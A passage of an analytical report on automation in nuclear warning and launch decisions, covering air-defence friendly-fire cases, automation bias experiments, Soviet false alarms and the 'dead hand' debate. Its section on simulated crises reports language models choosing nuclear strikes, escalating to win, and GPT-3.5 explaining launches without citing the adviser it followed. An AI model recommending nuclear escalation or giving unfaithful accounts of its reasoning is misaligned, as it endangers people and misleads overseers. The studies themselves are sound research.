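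Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Patriot shot down friendly aircraft despite having humans in the loop. That describes the first accident well, since the crew had to act to launch the missile. By Scharre's account, it does not fit the second, because the crew were under negative control without realising it.

Aegis also has an automatic mode. Before a fight, a ship's crew writes rules for which targets the system may engage and how. Some of these rules require a person to approve each shot. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at anything that meets the rule unless somebody stops it. A crew member can also turn a key that prevents the ship from firing at all.

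| | Patriot, Tornado | Patriot, F/A-18 | Aegis in Auto-Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act to fire | The crew | Nobody, once the launchers were ready | Nobody, once the rule is active and a target meets it |
| How people could stop it | By not firing | By leaving the launchers on standby or changing the mode | By cancelling the rule or turning the key |
| Rule in force | Positive control | Negative control | Negative control |
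| What training stressed | Speed and trust in the computer | Speed and trust in the computer | Knowing in advance what the ship will do |

Scharre thought this difference in training mattered more than the machinery. Aegis crews plan and test the automatic rules themselves, so they have to think about what might trigger those rules. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents, criticised training that consisted of set drills and left crews badly prepared for unusual situations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot crews needed more control over the system.

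The Navy's record is too flawed to prove the point. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the shot. No automatic mode was involved. The Navy then paid for years of research into decisions under stress, so its better practices may come as much from that disaster as from any older tradition.

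Patriot also had a harder task in 2003. About 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot tried to intercept only a handful of Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft for every real target, even a small error rate would produce mistaken shots. The number of accidents alone therefore cannot show which service trained its people better.

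### How far the comparison goes

Air defence crews have a good reason for using automatic modes that does not apply to nuclear crews. A missile may reach a ship within seconds, and a person who must approve every shot may be too slow to save the crew. Missile submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack. Even silo crews under attack have minutes, and launching their missiles would not stop the incoming warheads.

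Air defence crews also get more chances to learn than nuclear crews do. They track real aircraft every day. After the Tornado was lost, the Army could change its procedures during the war, although a second accident followed within two weeks. Nuclear crews have only exercises, and after a mistaken launch they might not get a chance to correct the procedure.

These differences make automatic launch harder to justify for nuclear weapons than for air defence, but some of the lessons from Patriot carry over. An officer who gives a preparatory order must know whether the system will then launch without a further order. This would matter greatly in a system like Perimeter, which a leader would activate in a crisis as a precaution. The Tornado case also shows that a crew can have the power to refuse but seldom use it, particularly after training that rewards speed. The next section covers experiments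 on this tendency, known as automation bias.

### What culture changes and what hardware fixes

A lock works regardless of what its users believe, as the Minuteman code did after 1977. Hardware can also remove a fault that discipline could not correct. Blair quotes a warning in a 1962 manual for Minuteman crews that a certain alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and that one more error could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, SAC could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

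Culture affects whether people use a halt that the hardware provides. The earlier model can include this by adding w, the chance that a person who has reached a decision is willing to act on it. A decision now takes effect only if the person acts and the message gets through, so wm replaces m. With h at 0.98 and m at 0.95, a false alarm leads to a launch 6.9% of the time under negative control if people always act, and 25.5% of the time if they act only four times in five (w = 0.8). Under positive control, the same drop in w reduces the chance of a launch after a false alarm from 1.9% to 1.5%, but also reduces the chance of retaliating after a real attack from 93% to 74%.

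If people are afraid to halt a launch, the effect is the same as a failed communications link, and better radios will not help. The habits Strategic Air Command taught suited positive control, because a crew that did nothing without an order was safe. Under negative control, the same crew would have to interrupt an approved procedure, perhaps on weak evidence, and answer for it afterwards. A state that switched between the two forms of control would be asking people to reverse their habits in the middle of a crisis.

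Written rules can help set those habits. The U.S. Air Force rules of 1996 allow a commander to break a particular safety rule in an emergency, but never to use a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating a launch order. A system under negative control would need an equally clear rule that protects anyone who halts a launch in good faith.

Culture also determines whether headquarters hears about anomalies. Blair cites a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. He treats the list as evidence of poor safety, but it could also mean that crews were conscientiously reporting even small faults. If the number fell sharply after a few commanders lost their jobs, headquarters could not tell from the figures whether the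 weapons had become safer or the crews had stopped reporting.

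## How automated warning changes the human decision

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have refused to fire, but their training had encouraged them to trust the computer. Critics of automated warning fear that a president could face a similar situation. The state would still formally follow positive control, since no missile could be launched without an explicit order. But if leaders gave that order whenever a machine recommended it, a launch would go ahead unless someone objected, much as under negative control.

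One argument is that when a machine assesses the evidence and recommends a response, people are left with little time to check its work. They would have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and after enough good recommendations they would approve them out of habit.

Even if a president approved every launch request, positive control would not fully become negative control, because the missiles would stay in their silos if a warhead killed him before he approved. But the system would lose its protection against false alarms. In the earlier model, h would fall to zero after a false alarm, and with m at 0.95, a launch would follow 95% of the time, compared with 100% under negative control.

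### How approval could become a habit

In conventional war, armed forces already use software for much of their assessment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. With it, an Army corps needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, senior American commanders reportedly received within minutes information that used to take hours or days. Twenty people cannot recheck everything that 2,000 once worked out, so they have to accept more of the software's output without checking it.

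Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that engineers would have to train a warning program on simulated attacks for lack of real ones. He expects armed forces to be wary of such a program because they want their systems to work and to be fully under their control. But these two goals can conflict, as they did over the Minuteman codes.

Horowitz also describes how automation could add to time pressure. If conventional war becomes fast enough, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, which would make launch on warning and predelegation more attractive. Hurried people also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement (the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1) and less on slower reasoning (his System 2). But faster missiles create similar pressure, and a faster warning system could relieve some of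 it.

There is less direct evidence that refusing takes more justification than agreeing. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully valid indicators contradicted it. This shows that people defer to machines, but the participants may have stopped looking at the other indicators without thinking about whether they would have to defend a refusal.

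Research on blame suggests that refusing might even be the easier choice. Kahn and colleagues note that people consistently judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. A leader who wants to avoid blame should therefore lean towards inaction. This would keep him from launching when doing nothing prevents a launch, but under negative control it would make him let the launch go ahead. A warning officer's choice is harder to predict, because confirming an alarm and rejecting it are both actions.

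Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more errors of automation bias with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But every alarm that nuclear warning crews have received of a nuclear attack on their country has been false, so they have learned to doubt alarms. Approval could become habitual only if a machine filtered out most of the false alarms before anyone saw them and built a good record on other events, such as test launches.

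### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives an account of the best-known false alarm in which much less depended on the Soviet officer Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov than in the popular version. In that version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by disbelieving a computer. Horowitz repeats it, writing that Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and that nuclear war could easily have resulted if he had trusted the machine.

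Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for a new network of early-warning satellites called Oko. The Soviet Union had accepted the network for service in December 1982, and seven of its satellites were working by September 1983. Computers processed the satellite data and produced an assessment automatically, but the operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer indicated that a missile had taken off from the United States. A few minutes later it indicated several more, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could not see any launch in the satellite picture, and Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at such a tense time, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the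 new system was known to raise false alarms. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. The computer sent it automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army. From there, the alarm and then Petrov's assessment appear to have gone to the General Staff's central command post. Officers at that post received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that they were ready to treat this one as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help.

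Petrov's report contributed to a correct assessment. If he had instead called the attack genuine and everyone above him had agreed, the General Staff would have set up a conference call with the country's leaders, who could have issued the preliminary command, which connects the launch system without launching anything. Under the procedure Podvig describes, the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before any launch order. No missiles were on their way, so there would have been no explosions, and a mistaken report from Petrov could at most have contributed to a preliminary command.

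This conclusion depends on people following the procedure. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning alone, and Korobushin, the retired missile general, had made that ability his main objective. But even Korobushin expected radar to confirm the satellites' warning, and in 1983 the radars had nothing to detect. In both accounts, therefore, several safeguards stood between Petrov and a war. The evidence for them comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available.

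A preliminary command would still have been dangerous because it would have given at least one reserve command post the conditional authority to retaliate described earlier. Podvig thinks leaders could have issued the command without overwhelming evidence because it was not a launch order. A false alarm during that dangerous autumn could therefore have removed one safeguard against a later mistake.

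Petrov is a good example of how a person can check a machine. He could compare the computer's warning with a picture, and he knew things about politics and strategy that the software did not take into account. If the software had given him only a probability of attack, he would have had less information with which to judge it.

### The Norwegian rocket and other Soviet alarms

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the warning system seems to have raised an alarm.

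The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal called Cheget, to talk to military leaders during the incident. This is the source of the common claim that Russia came close to launching. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal during the incident. No disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day. Even if he did use it during the alarm, he could only have issued the preliminary command, and no account claims that he did.

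If Podvig is right, the 1995 alarm tested a leader's judgement much less than Barrett and colleagues assumed, and their estimate for calm periods loses the only case it is based on.

Other Soviet alarms came from people misusing the equipment. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, operators processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither error started the retaliation procedure.

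People do not always follow automated orders. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic instruction to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one centre obeyed, because officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure.

Podvig attributes operators' scepticism about warnings partly to the poor quality of the equipment. Operators knew their warning systems were unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. More reliable equipment will produce fewer false alarms, but it will also give operators less reason to doubt the ones that remain.

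Russia's current rules might make that doubt more important. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are headed for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that the wording may be meant to keep attackers guessing, and that the procedure may have changed little. But if Russia did adopt launch on warning, it would no longer wait for explosions before launching, and an officer in Petrov's position would have fewer safeguards behind him.

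### Experiments with human subjects

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each person read five descriptions of a crisis between the United States and North Korea. Each description came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group had no help, while the other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a specially trained language model, although the student had written it.

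In the first four scenarios, participants learned after each decision whether North Korea had really launched. Of the two groups with an adviser, one received sound assessments every time, while the other received otherwise sound assessments but one absurdly high risk estimate in a calm situation. In the fifth scenario, the indicators again suggested little danger, but the adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a first strike.

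| Group | Share who launched a first strike in the fifth scenario |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser that had always been sound | 31.4% |
| Adviser that had failed once | 9.1% |

Four good assessments more than tripled the launch rate, and seeing a single failure removed the effect. The groups were small, though. The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the true gap between the first two groups could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

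Some of that increase may not be bias. An adviser's perfect record is some reason to revise a low estimate, although four scenarios are a short record for a decision to start a nuclear war. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether people would have deferred just as much to a confident human. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and they were deciding whether to strike first, not whether to retaliate after a warning.

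The same experiment included two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as participants and ran each ten times in every condition. Without an adviser, neither launched in the fifth scenario. With an adviser whose earlier advice had all been sound, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the warning data and did not mention the adviser. Both models are now old, but the result suggests a problem with using one AI system to check another. An officer might take the two systems' agreement as independent confirmation when the second had repeated the first one's error.

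For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

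This pattern is worrying for heads of state, who may know enough about AI to be impressed by it but have little time to learn how a particular warning system fails. It is more encouraging for specialist crews. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

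West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which might explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. The aircraft-identification task had no real consequences, so it gives only limited evidence about how an officer would judge a missile warning.

Horowitz adds in a 2026 article that people may also trust a machine too little. He expects people to be overconfident in a new technology at first and then, often after accidents, to enter a "trust gap" in which the technology is better than they believe. With experience, he expects their expectations to eventually match its performance. He illustrates the gap with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. Kahn and colleagues give a deadlier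 example from 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct reading from their Aegis system.

Too little trust in an automated nuclear warning system could also cause a mistaken launch. If a program correctly attributed an alarm to sunlight on clouds, a frightened leader might ignore that finding. Horowitz nevertheless thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile detection, to guard against automation bias.

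His final stage may be hard to reach in this field. People learn how far to trust a map program by using it and sometimes getting lost. A warning crew can learn how often its system raises false alarms, but it won't see how the system handles a nuclear attack unless one happens.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments might use language models to summarise warnings or draft the options a leader sees. In 2026 several researchers tested how such models behave when they must make the decisions.

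In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

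GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but it reached that level twice when a random "accident" in the game made its chosen action more extreme.

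The rules of the game help explain why the models escalated so much. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had access to the results of earlier turns. Their frequent escalation is therefore partly evidence that they were playing to win.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a continuing game. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Each model chose either a nuclear threat or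 nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers.

The models' answers agreed across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real policy differences. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models were more or less aggressive than people.

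*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language of the prompt given to nine models. The models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. In a version where the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate with the English prompt to 93%. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

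| Study | What the models did | How often they used nuclear weapons | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played rival leaders over many turns | Tactical use in 95% of games | The scoring rewards escalation |
| Jensen and colleagues | Picked one of five responses to each crisis | Under 2% of answers for every model | No human comparison, and no chance to negotiate |
| Touchent | Made the last move of a board game | From 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language | Launching always wins |

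Part of the gap between the first two studies arises because Payne's games gave players many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The scoring rules and the pressure of a continuing contest may explain much of the rest.

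Researchers can use games like these to find out what changes a model's advice, because they can alter one feature and run the same situation again. They cannot use them to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, since that rate depends so heavily on the rules and the prompt. No model in any of the three had to decide whether a sensor's warning was genuine. The games do show that an officer who asked a model once would not know whether it would give the same answer a minute later. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may behave differently.

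### How machines could give leaders more time

Horowitz argues that better software could make a mistaken launch less likely. A program that recognised a missile launch sooner would leave a leader more of the flight time for slower, more careful reasoning. It could also help staff identify a false alarm, and it would not get tired or angry, as human crews do.

In Blair's timetable, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess a satellite's report, so instant analysis could save at most that much time. Software could not get the president to the phone sooner or enable ground radars to detect missiles below the horizon. If leaders insist on waiting for radar, they cannot decide until the missiles come within its view. Podvig makes a similar point about the Soviet satellites, which could confirm an attack independently but could not give leaders more time to decide, because the country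 had no radars far enough forward.

Extra time to explain an alarm would help most when staff have the least time. On Barrett and colleagues' figures, staff would fail to explain about 40% of false alarms in the time that a submarine missile allows in a crisis. Three more minutes would cut that to about 17%, and software that halved the average time needed to explain an alarm would help about as much. The gain would be small for land-based missiles, since staff already have time to explain almost every false alarm.

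These gains depend on people using the extra time to check the warning. A government could instead use it to launch sooner, or an enemy could offset it with faster missiles. Horowitz expects the choice to depend on how confident a state is that its weapons would survive an attack. A confident state can keep its warning procedures slow and largely human, while a less confident one, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation.

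### When each effect would dominate

The expected number of mistaken launch orders in a year is the number of false alarms that reach a leader multiplied by the chance that the leader believes one and orders a launch. Better software should reduce the number of false alarms, but automation bias may raise the chance that the leader acts on each one. The expected number of mistaken orders falls only if false alarms decrease by a larger factor than that chance increases.

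In the experiment with 113 people, those with a consistently sound adviser launched 3.6 times as often as those with none, so an adviser with that effect would have to eliminate at least 72% of false alarms just to keep the risk from rising. People who had seen the adviser fail launched at almost the same rate as those without one, so eliminating even 4% of false alarms would reduce the risk. These figures come from amateurs in a survey and do not predict what a president would do, but they show how much the risk depends on what people know about the machine's failures.

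Filtering out false alarms would make even unbiased leaders more likely to believe the alarms that remained. A good program would remove the easy false alarms, such as those caused by a flock of birds or a faulty chip, and the ones that got through would look most like a real attack. A leader who had seen only a few alarms, all of them convincing, would have good reason to take the next one seriously.

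Automated warning would bring larger benefits if the software removed most false alarms, people spent the saved minutes on checking, and crews could still compare readings from separate sensors. It would also help if the state could wait for explosions before retaliating, because leaders who believed a false alarm would then be less likely to launch. The harm would be larger if the software gave a single recommendation without showing the evidence, if the military cut the staff who used to check it, and if its record was so good that nobody on duty had ever seen it fail.

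Training could change how much officers trust a warning system, but perhaps not for long. In the experiment, people saw the adviser fail only minutes before they had to decide whether to believe it. A warning officer might see a simulated failure in an annual exercise and then watch the real system give correct reports for the rest of the year.

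## The case for automating retaliation, and the replies

Warning software that only advises leaves the order to a president, who may be dead or out of time. Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States may therefore need a machine that can order retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz examined another attraction of such machines, that an enemy may take a nuclear threat more seriously if no person can withdraw it. They regard automated launch as extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

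Once switched on, either machine would launch when its conditions were met, without a further order, unless somebody stopped it. This is negative control if the term means a rule for what happens when no order arrives. Planners use the term for safeguards against unauthorised use, and in that sense such a machine would weaken negative control. Lowther and McGiffin's machine would launch in response to a nuclear attack, while the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments would fire nuclear weapons at countries that had used only conventional weapons.

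### The American "dead hand"

The argument for an American system has roughly these premises:

- Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States will detect an attack, choose a response and get the order out.
- Those steps take time, and missiles already leave far less of it than bombers did.
- New Russian and Chinese weapons leave even less time and are harder to detect. A RAND engineer whom Lowther and McGiffin quote thought that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might strike six minutes after launch.
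- A president may soon be unable to decide and pass on an order before an attack wrecks the command system.
- A machine could do so in time, using responses that the president had approved beforehand.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as land-based missiles carried on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence pointed to an imminent attack. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three, but also acknowledged AI's failings. The program that mastered the board game Go had learned by playing repeatedly, and nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and wrote that their main concern was the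 shrinking time, whatever the remedy.

Lowther and McGiffin were more definite five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), which describes how the system would work. After an election, the new president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which staff would enter into the system. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and, during an attack, show the president the pre-chosen response that fitted best. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so.

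To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different design would do each task. Their result would go forward only if they all agreed; otherwise, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin oppose giving a general AI any role and complain that critics imagine film villains instead of narrow software. As an American precedent, they cite a device on early B-52s that would set off the bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

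They argue that the design gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has already decided. But the president would have decided only how to respond to an attack, and the software would judge whether one was under way and which scenario it resembled. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the warning system wrongly reported an attack, and no plan for responding to attacks would have corrected that error.

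The planning would still be useful. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face these choices for the first time during a real attack. But a president could rehearse the choices without using automatic mode.

### How much time new weapons take away

Luke O'Brien, a historian and analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the claim about warning time in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He points out that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider released by a missile, is slower over a long route than an ordinary warhead, so leaders would have more time to respond. They might not know where the gliders would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach STRATCOM's base in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. Submarines can fire cruise missiles at Washington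 with little warning, but they could do that during the Cold War too.

AI Frontiers argues, to the contrary, that gliders evade sensors until late in their flight and so leave only single-digit minutes for a decision. The two views may differ because they measure decision time from detection by different sensors. Satellites should see the hot plume of the missile that carries a glider, as they would for any other missile, but a low flight path delays detection by ground radar. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would therefore lose little time, but American doctrine requires radar confirmation before a launch on warning, and waiting for it could use up most of the time available.

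Lowther and McGiffin also fear stealthy cruise missiles because sensors may miss them. If they do, a machine that reacts faster to warnings would not help, because there would be no warning. Only a system that responds to the explosions themselves, as Perimeter does, could retaliate.

In Blair's timetable, the last silo missile leaves ten minutes after the president decides, so to launch them all within six minutes, a machine would have to speed up the steps after the decision as well. An attacker with a few very fast missiles would probably aim them at leaders and command posts anyway. Preserving some means of ordering retaliation, even a slow one, would then be more urgent than speeding up the launch.

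### Submarines still need an order

O'Brien's main answer to the fear of a disarming attack is that some American missile submarines are always at sea. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths, and possibly the loss of the country's leaders, before responding. But an automatic launch would not save those people, since American missiles cannot stop warheads already in flight. It could save them only by deterring an attack that the submarines would not deter, and it is hard to imagine an enemy who would be willing to suffer retaliation from submarines hours later but not retaliation within minutes.

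Submarines alone do not guarantee retaliation, because their crews still need an order. The combination to the safe that holds an American submarine's firing key arrives with the launch order, so a crew whose government had been destroyed might be unable to fire. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, an Air Force One that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort like Britain's. A letter would work only if the crew also had another way to open the safe, which would make an unauthorised launch easier. All these measures still leave the decision to a person, and better command posts would not create a new way for a war to start by mistake.

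The argument from survival is stronger for countries other than the United States. Johnson, like Horowitz, expects automation to tempt states that doubt their ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, he adds China and perhaps Russia to the examples of North Korea and Pakistan. By that reasoning, the United States needs a dead hand less than most nuclear states do. A country with few hidden weapons and a vulnerable leader has more reason to want one, but it may also have worse sensors to run it with.

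### Mistakes, deception and hacking

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded the attack was real. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in an actual attack, so only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would know the alarm was false.

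Requiring several algorithms to agree would not have helped, because they would all have read the same tape. The requirement also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If three algorithms each recognise 95% of attacks, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise only 86%. In the other 14%, Lowther and McGiffin would bring in a person, but an automatic mode is most needed when nobody is available. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether the machine should launch or hold fire if the algorithms disagreed and no one answered.

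O'Brien expects an enemy to feed sensors misleading data before a war and destroy them once it starts. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but a warning system might be unable to tell whether a sensor had gone silent because of an attack or a fault. Designing the system to tolerate lost data may cause it to miss an attack, but otherwise it may mistake a fault for one. Johnson adds that people seldom make the same mistake in the same way, whereas AI systems might all fail at once and keep repeating the error.

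Hackers could exploit such a system too. Johnson gives the example of a virus that infected the cockpit systems of American drones at a Nevada air base in 2011 and was very hard to detect. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that an intruder might try to start a war between two enemies or to weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Sabotage meant to weaken retaliation would be especially dangerous to a government that trusted its dead hand and neglected its other means of retaliating.

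None of these critics wants to keep AI out of military work altogether. O'Brien would use it to help intelligence analysts, and cites the case of the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

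Lin also sees uses for AI in predicting when parts will fail, planning routes for cruise missiles, and vetting the people who handle nuclear weapons. He considers a use less risky if it meets more of these conditions:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Civilian industry is developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against known facts.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
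- Someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. A dead hand in automatic mode would fail at least the first four, since its mistakes could start a nuclear war, no business needs a similar system, nobody would review its decision, and there are no real nuclear attacks to test it against. It might meet the fifth if crews could return it to manual mode. On the last condition, Lin observes that a way to disable missiles after an accidental launch would make an automated system less risky, though he does not recommend building the system. However, an enemy who hacked the disabling mechanism could use it to stop a genuine retaliation.

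He also argues against judging AI separately from the forces it would serve. A country that gave up its silo missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false warning from a person or a program would be less dangerous.

### A threat that no one can withdraw

The argument from coercion begins with the problem that an opponent who can retaliate may not believe a nuclear threat, since a leader who carried it out would risk the destruction of his own country. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader may be unable to convince an opponent that he would start a nuclear war on purpose, but he can create a risk that one will start anyway. Schelling imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge until the other gives in.

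Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to machines. Leaders can already raise the risk by putting forces on alert, making public threats or authorizing officers to launch, but somebody must still choose to fire. The suicidal consequences of firing won't deter a computer unless its programmers make it account for them. A leader who switches on an automated system gives up some freedom to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other side should then be more likely to believe the threat and yield.

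Schelling discussed such a device, which he called a "little black box". Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes his argument that the more automatic the box is, the less reason an enemy has to test its owner's nerve.

But leaders may not need a machine to make retaliation believable. Johnson cites work by Rose McDermott and colleagues on the psychology of revenge, which helps explain why policymakers would readily retaliate even when doing so could achieve nothing. An attacker who destroyed a country's cities should therefore expect the survivors to strike back. This weakens the case for automating retaliation more than the case for automating threats over smaller stakes, because leaders would have much less to avenge in those disputes.

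### What British politicians and the public thought

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, humans keep control of the weapons. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

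They ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). Members of the public read either the automated or the non-automated threat, while the MPs read both in random order. The first sample's wording stated that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed this from the later studies because a real system might have an override.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
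|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses Putin's line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

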